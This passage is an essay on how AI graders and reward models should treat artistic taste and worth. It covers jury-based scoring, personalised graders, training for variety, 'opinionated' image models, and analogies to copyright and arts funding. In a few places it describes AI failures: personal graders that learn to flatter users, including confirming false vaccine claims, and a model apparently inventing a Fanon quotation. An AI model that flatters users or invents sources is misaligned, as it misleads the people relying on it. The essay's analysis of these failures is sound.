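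If a developer picks twelve jurors at random from the 100 readers, about seven will prefer the plain poem, and the system will normally favour it. If the developer reserves eight of the twelve seats for readers who prefer ornate poems, the ornate one wins. A model trained on that jury's votes with β at 0.1 would write ornate poems about 999 times in 1,000. The choice of jurors can therefore change which style wins, but the style preferred by the minority of jurors still loses unless the developer also uses the vote shares to set the mix of styles.

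Gordon and colleagues tested the system on toxic online comments, not on art. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. In the original dataset, 74 percent of the raters were white. The moderators' juries gave people who weren't white 2.9 times as much representation, and this changed the verdict on about 14 percent of comments. Raters had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest. This shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

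Whoever chooses the jury can stack it. Gordon and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that ordinary training also has a jury, made up of whoever labeled the data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites recent work in which who the annotators were and how their disagreements were handled changed the trained model's behavior. Gordon and colleagues want developers to publish their juries so that people can challenge them, as lawyers can challenge the removal of a juror in court. Their software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. For example, if seven jurors prefer the plain poem and five the ornate one, replacing two of the seven with jurors who prefer the ornate poem would reverse the verdict.

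Juries can also make one woman's or one conservative's opinion stand for every woman's or every conservative's. Gordon and colleagues avoid part of this problem by modelling individuals and showing how much the members of a group disagree. But the developer still chooses jurors by group, and race or party may be a poor predictor of whether someone likes ornate verse. For poetry, it would make more sense to choose jurors by what they read. Someone would then have to decide which readers belong, which is also the difficulty with Walker and Depoorter's "Community of Practice" in copyright.

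### A grader for each reader

If the system can predict each juror's rating, a developer can drop the jury and use each person's predicted ratings to train a model or select answers for that person. The 60 readers then get plain poems and the 40 get ornate ones. On Kölbel's account of taste, this may be the only way to give every reader a correct score, because what is correct differs between readers.

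The grader has to learn a new reader's taste from their choices. Suppose readers pick their preferred style four times out of five. Before a new reader makes any choices, the best estimate is a 40 percent chance that they prefer ornate poems. If they choose an ornate poem once, the chance rises to 73 percent, and if they choose three in a row, it rises to 98 percent.

Gordon and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that individual judgements are predictable. Their system's predictions for jurors that moderators had chosen were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating for everyone. But those jurors had already rated many comments, and toxicity may be easier to predict than taste in poetry. Krea, the company whose taste shaped the image generator Flux Krea, has announced plans for models that learn each user's aesthetic preferences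 and improve with use.

A personal grader can cut its user off from unfamiliar work, because training amplifies a majority among one person's choices just as it does among a hundred people's. A reader who picks ornate poems four times in five seems to want a plain one now and then. With β at 0.1, the trained model would write about a million ornate poems for every plain one. The young reader in Hume's example, who loves Ovid, might never come across Horace. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the mix of poems in proportion to the reader's choices, or by letting the reader ask for something unfamiliar, though readers may not think to ask.

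Flattery is a more serious problem with political essays. Someone who always chooses essays that agree with them will get a grader that rewards agreement, and a parent who believes that the measles vaccine causes autism will get essays confirming it. The best solution is to personalise only part of the score. The penalty for factual errors would be the same for everyone, while each user's choices would determine how much style counts. This would prevent the false essays about vaccines, but a user could still keep getting accurate, one-sided essays about taxes.

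### Training for variety

A developer can also change the training objective instead of the score. Slocum and colleagues noticed that the usual KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards variety, and it keeps the text close to what the reference model would write, which helps keep it fluent. They gave each job its own weight:

average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Here α is the weight on variety, not the typicality bias of the previous section. H(π) is the entropy of the model's outputs, which is higher when they are less predictable. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the reference model would have been unlikely to write them. Setting α equal to β gives back the ordinary objective. If p is the share of people who prefer answer y, the solution for two answers is

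π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model writes both styles equally often. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 then lowers the share of plain poems from 98 to 88 percent. At α = 1 the share falls to 60 percent, which is also the share of readers who prefer plain poems.

The formula also shows how increasing variety can produce nonsense. Suppose the reference model is a million times less likely to write a given garbled page than a given poem. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the exponent β/α is 0.1, which reduces that factor of a million to about four. A low reward still makes the garbled page less likely, but the larger α weakens that effect too, and there are far more ways to write nonsense than to write a poem.

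Slocum and colleagues found that a small language model, Mistral-7B, did best between the ordinary setting and full proportionality. With α at twice β, its stories about a doctor no longer kept returning to Dr. Amelia and her father, though some sentences were odd. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the *temperature*, which makes each word choice more random. That also made the stories more varied, but one of the printed examples turned into fragments of computer code. The new method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature alone in all nine combinations of quality and variety measures.

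They also had the models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. With α at twice β, the opinions were about as varied as with high-temperature sampling, and the answers were more coherent. But one printed answer, on whether class divides people more than nationality, includes a clumsy supporting quotation attributed to the writer Frantz Fanon, with a page number. The model probably invented the quotation.

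Another approach rewards answers for being both good and different from one another. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a program that expands a user's short request into a detailed description for an image generator. When they trained it mainly on the quality of the resulting pictures, it could settle on one safe style. They therefore added a reward for visual differences among pictures made from the same request. They tried phasing this reward out, but the pictures quickly became less varied once its weight was too small. The report gives no figures for this.

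In a simple version with plain and ornate poems, each poem gets a bonus equal to a weight w times the share of the model's poems in the other style. When most poems are plain, ornate ones get the larger bonus. With β at 0.1, training would settle at about 96 percent plain poems if w is 0.1 and 67 percent if w is 1. A very large w leads to an even split whatever readers prefer, so this method produces variety without necessarily representing anyone. Nonsense could also get a bonus for being different, so the developer should give the bonus only to poems that pass a quality check.

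Whether more variety pleases readers depends on how many poems they see. The table assumes that each reader likes only one of the two styles:

| What the model writes | Readers who like a single poem | Readers who like at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 98% plain (ordinary training) | 60% | 62% |
| 88% plain (α = 0.2) | 58% | 72% |
| 67% plain (bonus with w = 1) | 53% | 86% |
| 60% plain (α = 1, or five separate models) | 52% | 88% |
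| Each reader's own style (ideal personal graders) | 100% | 100% |

If each reader gets one poem, matching the split pleases fewer readers than always writing for the majority, because many in both groups get the wrong style. If each reader can choose from three, matching the split is much better. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern on hard school mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the ordinary model solved 1.4 percent and a slightly more varied one solved 1.2 percent, but with 128 attempts the varied model solved 58 percent and the ordinary one 49 percent. On problems of medium difficulty, the ordinary model stayed ahead even with 128 attempts.

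Matching people's choices also preserves their mistakes. If everyone prefers one poem but a tenth of them click the wrong button, a model that matches the split exactly will write like the poem nobody prefers 10 percent of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of whether annotators find social media posts hateful or merely offensive, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may only mean that one person misread the post. It suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that reward models also become overconfident by averaging away such splits.

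Even a sincere minority doesn't always deserve a share of the output. If 5 percent of parents believe that the measles vaccine causes autism, a proportional model might make that false claim in one essay out of twenty. A developer can prevent this by penalising factual errors before giving the remaining views their shares. That won't exclude a racist poem that makes no factual claim, so the developer also has to decide that some preferences don't count, a moral judgement that no survey of preferences can settle. But representing minorities can also help identify hateful posts, when only a minority of annotators recognised them as hateful.

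### An editor with a stated taste

The opposite strategy is to choose one taste and say so. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announces an image generator the company developed with Krea and calls it "opinionated". The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's reasons. Krea thinks broad data helps with goals that have a right answer, such as legible lettering or the correct number of fingers, but it considers mixing tastes "almost adversarial" for beauty. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both will please neither.

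According to one reader's notes on Krea's method, *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), mixed tastes lead to simple, symmetrical compositions and softened textures. The reader also writes that fewer than a million carefully chosen examples were enough to improve the pictures considerably.

Krea's argument doesn't fit the two poems very well. If readers vote between the plain poem and one halfway between plain and ornate, the plain poem should win 60 to 40, so training on votes produces the majority's favourite rather than a compromise. The argument is stronger when there are more than two tastes. Suppose three equal groups each have a different favourite and all put the same bland picture second. The bland picture beats each favourite by two votes to one, so a reward model trained on the votes will score it highest.

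The evidence that building a model on one declared taste gives better results is weaker than the argument for it. The blog's author had an AI model describe three photographs, then gave the descriptions to Flux Krea, which was built on one team's taste, and to an OpenAI image generator. In the first comparison, the author thought OpenAI's picture was more correct and Krea's much more appealing. This is one person's opinion about a few pictures, and it doesn't show how many people would agree.

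A magazine works in a similar way. An editor who prefers ornate poems may print nothing else, which suits 40 of the 100 readers, and the other 60 can buy a different magazine. Nobody expects the editor to average the readers' tastes, and a poet whose work is rejected can send it elsewhere. The same defence works for an image generator as long as people know whose taste it follows and have real alternatives. It works less well for a model built into a phone or required by an employer.

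People also expect a generator to follow their instructions, whereas a magazine's readers don't commission its poems. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that general aesthetic training serves "an imaginary, abstract person" rather than the actual user. They accept a popular style as a default, as long as the model departs from it on request. An opinionated model should also depart from its preferred style on request.

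Krea has since moved towards variety. Lee and colleagues designed Krea 2 to cover many styles and did not want its prompt expander to impose a house style. But staff who knew the model well supplied all the human preference labels, and Krea trained its general aesthetic grader on the preference data from that stage. A small group therefore still influences which pictures count as good, even though another reward encourages varied pictures.

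When other people reuse a grader or the pictures, they can also drop the statement of whose taste the grader represents. For example, developers treated the scores from Schuhmann's LAION predictor as a general measure of quality.

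## The case for judging worth and the case for declining

An editor who prints only ornate poems can defend the choice because readers know whose taste the magazine follows and can buy another. That defence isn't available for the scores used to train a general chatbot, which most users never see. People who think graders should decline to judge worth can argue from four premises:

- Graders are not competent to judge worth where informed people disagree.
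- Their verdicts influence an enormous amount of what gets made.
- Their mistakes fall mostly on new and unpopular work.
- Users and audiences are better placed to decide what is good.

The argument that a grader should score correctness, fidelity and craft, and give no points for worth, depends partly on the assumption that users will decide whatever the grader leaves open. Often the reference model's habits or a leftover preference for length determines the result instead.

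### Competence that nobody can check

Holmes thought that people trained only in law were poor judges of pictures, and Scalia thought there was nothing to judge. Soucek points out that these arguments conflict. Judges can be bad at assessing pictures only if some opinions of pictures are better than others, and in that case someone with better judgment could advise them. The same objection applies to AI graders. A reward model that agrees with screenwriters about two-thirds of the time has learned something about fiction, and later models will probably learn more.

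One argument for declining is that developers can't check a grader's competence on contested work. Tests of literary judgement mostly leave out the pairs that divide readers. When a grader ranks one of two disputed poems higher, nobody can tell whether its choice reflects something that half the readers missed or just an odd preference. A chess program's skill can be measured by whether it wins, but Arielli (2024) argues in *Made by and for humans?* that taste has no single "ground truth", the reference data that developers use to check a model. One person finds a photograph of a sunset beautiful, while another calls it kitsch, partly to stand apart from the people who like it. A grader could learn to predict who will call it kitsch, and developers could test those predictions, but the results wouldn't show who was right.

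This reply holds only when the works being compared are close in merit. When the gap is wide, as it is between Milton and Ogilby, hardly anyone would demand a special test before trusting a grader that ranked Milton higher.

### Influence on a large scale

Film studios, publishers and the people who set school curricula also shape taste, and few people ask them to stop judging. One could therefore argue that a grader's reach is a reason to judge carefully rather than abstain.

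But graders' influence may be harder to escape. *The Message Hidden Within the Pattern* applies the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which people adopt a simple measure of a rich value in place of the value itself. For example, if a website ranked pictures by predicted appeal, photographers who used it might start to judge their own work by that score. Film-makers can come to judge their work by box office figures in the same way, so the problem isn't unique to AI, but an automated system can score a picture before any person has looked at it.

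Using a variety of graders would help. Soucek discusses legal scholars who want judges to use different theories of art, so that no theory becomes official. He objects that varying which views judges disfavour wouldn't satisfy free speech law. The idea is more promising for training, because a low training score wrongs no particular artist. The concern there is that the range of work will narrow, and ten graders with different tastes would narrow it less than one. But their tastes would have to differ substantially, and developers who buy similar data and copy each other's methods may not produce such graders.

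### Mistakes about new work

The obvious weakness of Holmes's examples, Goya and Manet, is that we remember the artists whom the public eventually came to admire. Most pictures that repel people at first probably never win them over, so a grader that marks down strange work may usually be right. But marking down good strange work does much more harm than letting bad strange work through. A user can delete a bad picture in a second, whereas few users will notice if training removes a whole manner of painting from a generator's usual output.

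Arielli thinks that interesting art often violates average expectations, and that a system built on those expectations risks producing "artificial kitsch". Music software that matched average taste would keep writing verses and choruses, while software that ignored it might write music that most people find hard to listen to, like Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone pieces. Arielli suggests, among other things, a setting that lets listeners choose how complex the music should be.

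Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that we should not want AI to match human values fully in art. In *The Art of Misalignment*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, she discusses the idea that future AI might create aesthetic value by challenging people's tastes instead of copying them.

The public may give a valuable challenge and a plain failure equally bad scores when they first appear. Someone has to pick out the strange pictures worth keeping, which means judging their worth. Concern for new work therefore counts against scoring by average preference, but it doesn't clearly favour giving no score. If the reference model almost never produces a style, a grader that abstains will leave that style just as rare.

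### Leaving it to users

A user who dislikes a poem can ask for another, and knows better than any grader what the poem was for. Guo and colleagues compare image generators with photo-editing software, which would seem absurd if it restricted blur because most people prefer sharp pictures. They also reject the argument that enforcing a fixed taste keeps users safe. Incitement is dangerous, but a gloomy or grotesque picture only departs from a norm, and they think suppressing it protects the company's reputation, not the user.

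One objection is that people's choices can be a poor guide to what they value. Julia Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) examines the common assumption that preferences are concrete expressions of values. Someone may pick an easy poem every evening and still wish they read harder ones. Choices also depend on what is on offer. In a paper on state funding, Ori Lev argues that if the arts were left solely to the market, people would lack some of the conditions they need to develop certain capacities.

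But to build a grader that corrects for this, developers would have to guess, with little evidence, what people would choose if they chose better. Showing users three different poems, or asking what they hope to get from reading, would be less presumptuous. Either way the user still decides, though only among the kinds of poem the model can write.

### Ranking, pass marks and lotteries

Defenders of judging worth point out that training makes some outputs more likely than others, and argue that if worth doesn't decide which, something else will. They add that some works are better by standards both sides of a dispute accept, and that people often ask for good writing or for a frank opinion of what they have written.

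The comparison with copyright is weakest on ranking, which reward models must do and courts need not. Courts decide only whether a work qualifies, so they can grant copyright to good and bad work alike, as the Supreme Court did with the circus posters. Training that makes a model more likely to write sonnets makes it less likely to write other poems, so a reward model is more like an arts funder with a hundred applicants and enough money for ten.

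Such a funder could still avoid ranking competent work by rejecting the hopeless applications and drawing lots among the rest. A developer can do something similar by scoring every competent poem 1 and garbled text 0. The exact solution then removes nearly all the garbled text and keeps the different kinds of competent poem in the same proportions as in the reference model.

So training doesn't strictly force a developer to rank competent poems. But without a ranking, the kinds of poem that the reference model wrote more often remain more likely. If it wrote seven rhymed poems for every two in free verse, a rhymed poem would be 3.5 times as likely as one in free verse. To make them equally likely, the developer would have to decide what counts as a separate kind of poem and adjust the scores for each kind.

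Arts funders also have procedures that graders lack. According to the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the law required the agency's expert panels to reflect diverse artistic views and include knowledgeable lay people. The chair could not fund a project that the agency's council had rejected. Only a handful of roughly 100,000 awards had led to formal complaints about misused funds or abuse of the public's trust. That record suggests a funder can rank art for decades without constant scandal, but it doesn't show how many good projects the panels turned down.

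In another way, a reward model's judgments are easier to defend than a funder's. Rejecting an application affects a person with a project, but no one has a comparable stake in the poems a model writes in training. Readers who get less variety still have grounds for complaint, as do writers whose own work the same grader may later filter or score.

### What happens when worth is left out

When a grader gives no points for worth, even a slight preference for length can determine which poem the model writes. Someone who favors declining to judge can reply that developers should find and remove such preferences, though few are as easy to measure as the one for length.

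Scoring worth doesn't remove these preferences either. It adds another term to the total, which helps only if that term is accurate enough to outweigh them. If the score for worth comes from voters who like familiar text, it may reinforce the biases it was supposed to correct. The argument from silence therefore depends on how accurately the grader judges worth.

The appeal to shared standards has a different problem. Readers who disagree about a story's ending may agree that the middle drags, but a fault they agree on is one of craft, which a grader can already penalise without judging worth. The two positions therefore differ less than they seem to, since "craft" can include stale phrases, thin characters and anything else that both sides recognise as a fault.

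Soucek mentions pluralists who hold that some evaluations of a work are better than others, even though several incompatible ones may have merit. A grader built on this view would mark down a story that no reasonable standard favours and score the rest equally. Supporters of judging and of declining could probably both accept that, but they would still argue about which standards are reasonable.

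Declining to judge works less well when a user asks for criticism. A novelist who asks "Is my book any good?" gets no help from being told that tastes differ. A model that gives a verdict is arguably just doing what the novelist asked, but to train that model, the developer still needs a grader that can tell good criticism from bad.

That grader can assess much of a critique without judging the novel's worth. It can check that the critique quotes the book accurately, points to faults the author can find on the page and takes account of what the author was trying to do. A critique could pass all these checks and still be wrong about the book. Frank criticism needs some standard of worth, and the critic should tell the author which one it is using.

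### Promoting excellence

In political philosophy, *perfectionism* is the view that governments should promote good ways of living. The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) contrasts it with the instrumentalist view that the state should only secure justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joseph Raz's warning that a strictly neutral state would endanger much of the culture that people value. Wall's *The legacy of Joseph Raz* credits him with uniting perfectionism and liberalism. Raz also held that there are many good ways of life, which no one person can combine. A developer who followed him would reward good sonnets and good free verse, and mark down bad examples of both, rather than look for the one best style.

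Thomas Nagel, also quoted in the encyclopedia, thinks that creating and preserving the best things matters as much as spreading what is good enough. *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect*, by the philosopher Matthew Kramer, defends arts funding because outstanding achievements can help give every citizen good reason for self-respect. It is doubtful how far Kramer's argument extends to AI. A community may take pride in its poets, but it is less obvious why a fine poem from a chatbot should give anyone there more reason for self-respect.

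The usual objection to perfectionism is that it fails to respect people who reasonably disagree. Perfectionists answer that respecting people as thinkers doesn't require respecting every view they hold, because they can change their minds. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that people's deepest beliefs are so central to their search for meaning that a government that denigrates those beliefs treats the people as less worthy. This argument is strong for religion and probably for politics, but much weaker for a preference for ornate verse.

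*Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* discusses a milder version, in which the state promotes the good life only by moderate measures. In training, how moderate the effect is depends on the score gap and β. According to the encyclopedia, seeing a Picasso might be better than seeing a Braque, but not infinitely better. If a grader scored Picasso-style pictures 0.5 higher than Braque-style ones, and β were 0.1, a generator that had made both equally often would end up making about 148 Picasso-style pictures for every Braque-style one. To keep the ratio to two to one, the gap would have to be about 0.07. Someone who thinks one style is only somewhat better should not want the ratio that ordinary training would produce.

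Ronald Dworkin tried to justify public support for art without ranking ways of life. He said a government may not spend money on the assumption that looking at a Titian is more worthwhile than watching football on television. But he thought people should act as trustees for a rich culture, one that offers later generations many distinct possibilities. On this view, a developer could reward a range of styles without deciding which is best.

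Critics doubt that this is neutral. Someone has to decide which differences make a culture richer, since ten thousand poems about different brands of shoe are varied too. Some also think Dworkin assumed that high art is especially valuable, because he argued that popular culture gains by borrowing from it.

In *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, the philosopher Jack Hume (2024) argues that funding diverse art improves cultural literacy, which helps citizens understand themselves and each other, including citizens who never visit a gallery. He adds that supporters can sincerely give this reason only if arts funding is an effective way to improve cultural literacy compared with the alternatives. By the same test, a developer who rewarded ornate poems on the grounds that they improve cultural literacy should show that this works better than offering every reader a few different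 styles.

### Private companies, but few of them

These philosophers are mostly writing about governments, which can tax and imprison people. Soucek quotes a Supreme Court opinion from 2000 which said that judgements about art "are for the individual to make, not for the Government to decree". Under that distinction, a private developer counts as an individual and may have whatever taste it likes. So the best legal reason for neutrality, the danger of an official taste, doesn't directly apply to it.

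But few companies can build the most capable models, and a taste several of them share could be almost as hard to avoid as an official one. Two examples Soucek takes from other scholars help show when this matters. If the government withheld cheap postage from magazines that lacked aesthetic excellence, courts would surely strike the rule down, though cheap postage is only a subsidy. Offering grants to people who write symphonies instead of jazz is very different from threatening to stop the welfare payments of anyone who chooses jazz. The cases differ partly in what people can normally count on receiving.

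An image generator with a declared taste resembles the grant for symphonies. A general chatbot that people use for letters, eulogies and school plays is closer to the postal service. This gives the developer a moral reason for restraint, though it gives users no legal right to neutrality. The moral reason gets stronger as alternatives disappear. Guo and colleagues propose a practical form of restraint, a control that lets users weaken or switch off the aesthetic training.

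### Why the grader's role matters

Soucek's test for courts, how much an unfavourable verdict harms the artist, also helps with graders, though some harm readers more than artists.

A score for worth needs the most caution when it is used as a *training signal*, because small gaps between scores can have large effects and users never see the alternatives. A developer can reasonably score wide differences in quality, give close calls equal scores, and check how the mix of styles changes.

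A *data filter* is the role most like copyright, since there is no limit on how many pictures a developer can admit. A low bar is therefore attractive, because it can remove corrupted files and spam while keeping both the Cortès and the Cubist Picasso. A high bar is worse than a bad training score in one respect, because users may be unable to get a style from the model if the filter kept it out of the training data.

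Judging worth does less direct harm on a *benchmark*. The publisher can report several scores from judges with different tastes without having to combine them. Graders also seem better at comparing systems' average performance than at choosing between two stories. But developers competing for a place on a leaderboard will train their models to score well on it, which makes the benchmark an indirect training signal.

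When someone asks a critic for an opinion, the critic should usually give one. The author can read the reasons, disagree and ask somebody else. The main danger is flattery, but an AI critic that declined to judge would be nearly as useless as one that praised everything.

An *examiner* has power over a particular person, who can't ignore the mark, so the argument for declining here is about fairness to that person. The examiner should publish its criteria, accept any defensible position and let a human marker hear appeals. Where the decision is only pass or fail, Stevens's test from obscenity law is a good model, and the work should pass if some reasonable readers would find serious merit in it.

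### The six cases again

The table shows how a grader would handle the six earlier cases under each position. In every case except the school essay, the grader is assumed to be scoring competing answers in training.

| Case | Declining to judge worth | Judging worth |
|---|---|---|
| Dadaist collage | Rewards the requested ugliness | Rewards it too, and prefers the wittier of two ugly collages |
| Cliché-ridden and original stories | Ties them, unless clichés count as a fault of craft | Prefers the original story |
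| Essays on abortion rights | Equal scores | Equal scores, unless the grader treats one side as part of merit |
| Essay with false medical claim | Low score for the false claim | Low score for the false claim |
| Racist verse | High marks for craft; any penalty comes from a separate moral rule | Depends on whether a vile message makes a poem worse |
| School essay | Marks accuracy, relevance and argument | Also gives credit for insight |

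Under both positions, an evaluator would rank the ugly collage above a pretty one, because the user asked for ugliness. The positions differ only when two collages are equally ugly, and a developer can safely let the user choose between them.

They also agree about the vaccine essay, whose central claim is false. On abortion, a perfectionist who was sure that one side was right might want to reward that side's essay. But a developer who accepts Wall's restricted principle, of neutrality between ideals that reason can't rank, would score the essays equally if the dispute is between such ideals. Equal scoring is the better policy for a general chatbot, because a grader that can't separate an essay's worth from its position shouldn't score its worth.

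The two stories show most clearly how the positions differ. If the grader scores them equally, the model will keep writing whichever kind it already wrote more often, probably the clichéd kind. If the grader always prefers originality, the model will serve readers who want a familiar, comforting story less well. The best compromise is to mark down clichés that readers on both sides notice and mind, keep some stories of each kind, and have the model say plainly that a draft is clichéd when its author asks.

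Both positions can support a low total score for the racist verse, but for different reasons. A grader that declines to judge worth should leave the marks for metre alone and apply an openly stated rule against contempt for a race. David Hume would count the message against the poem itself. A rule against contempt must distinguish a work that expresses it from one that portrays it, or it will penalise a good deal of literature about racism. When Congress debated a ban on funding art that denigrated a religion or race, Representative Pat Williams warned that the ban would exclude *The Merchant of Venice*.

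The examiner can't abstain on the essay about *Macbeth*, because the pupil needs a mark. Supporters of either position wouldn't mark the pupil down for blaming the witches instead of Macbeth, but they disagree about whether to mark insight. Leaving it out would make the mark fairer in one way but less useful, because the exercise is partly meant to teach insight. An AI examiner could score the checkable criteria and pass unusual readings to a teacher, who can ask the pupil what they meant.
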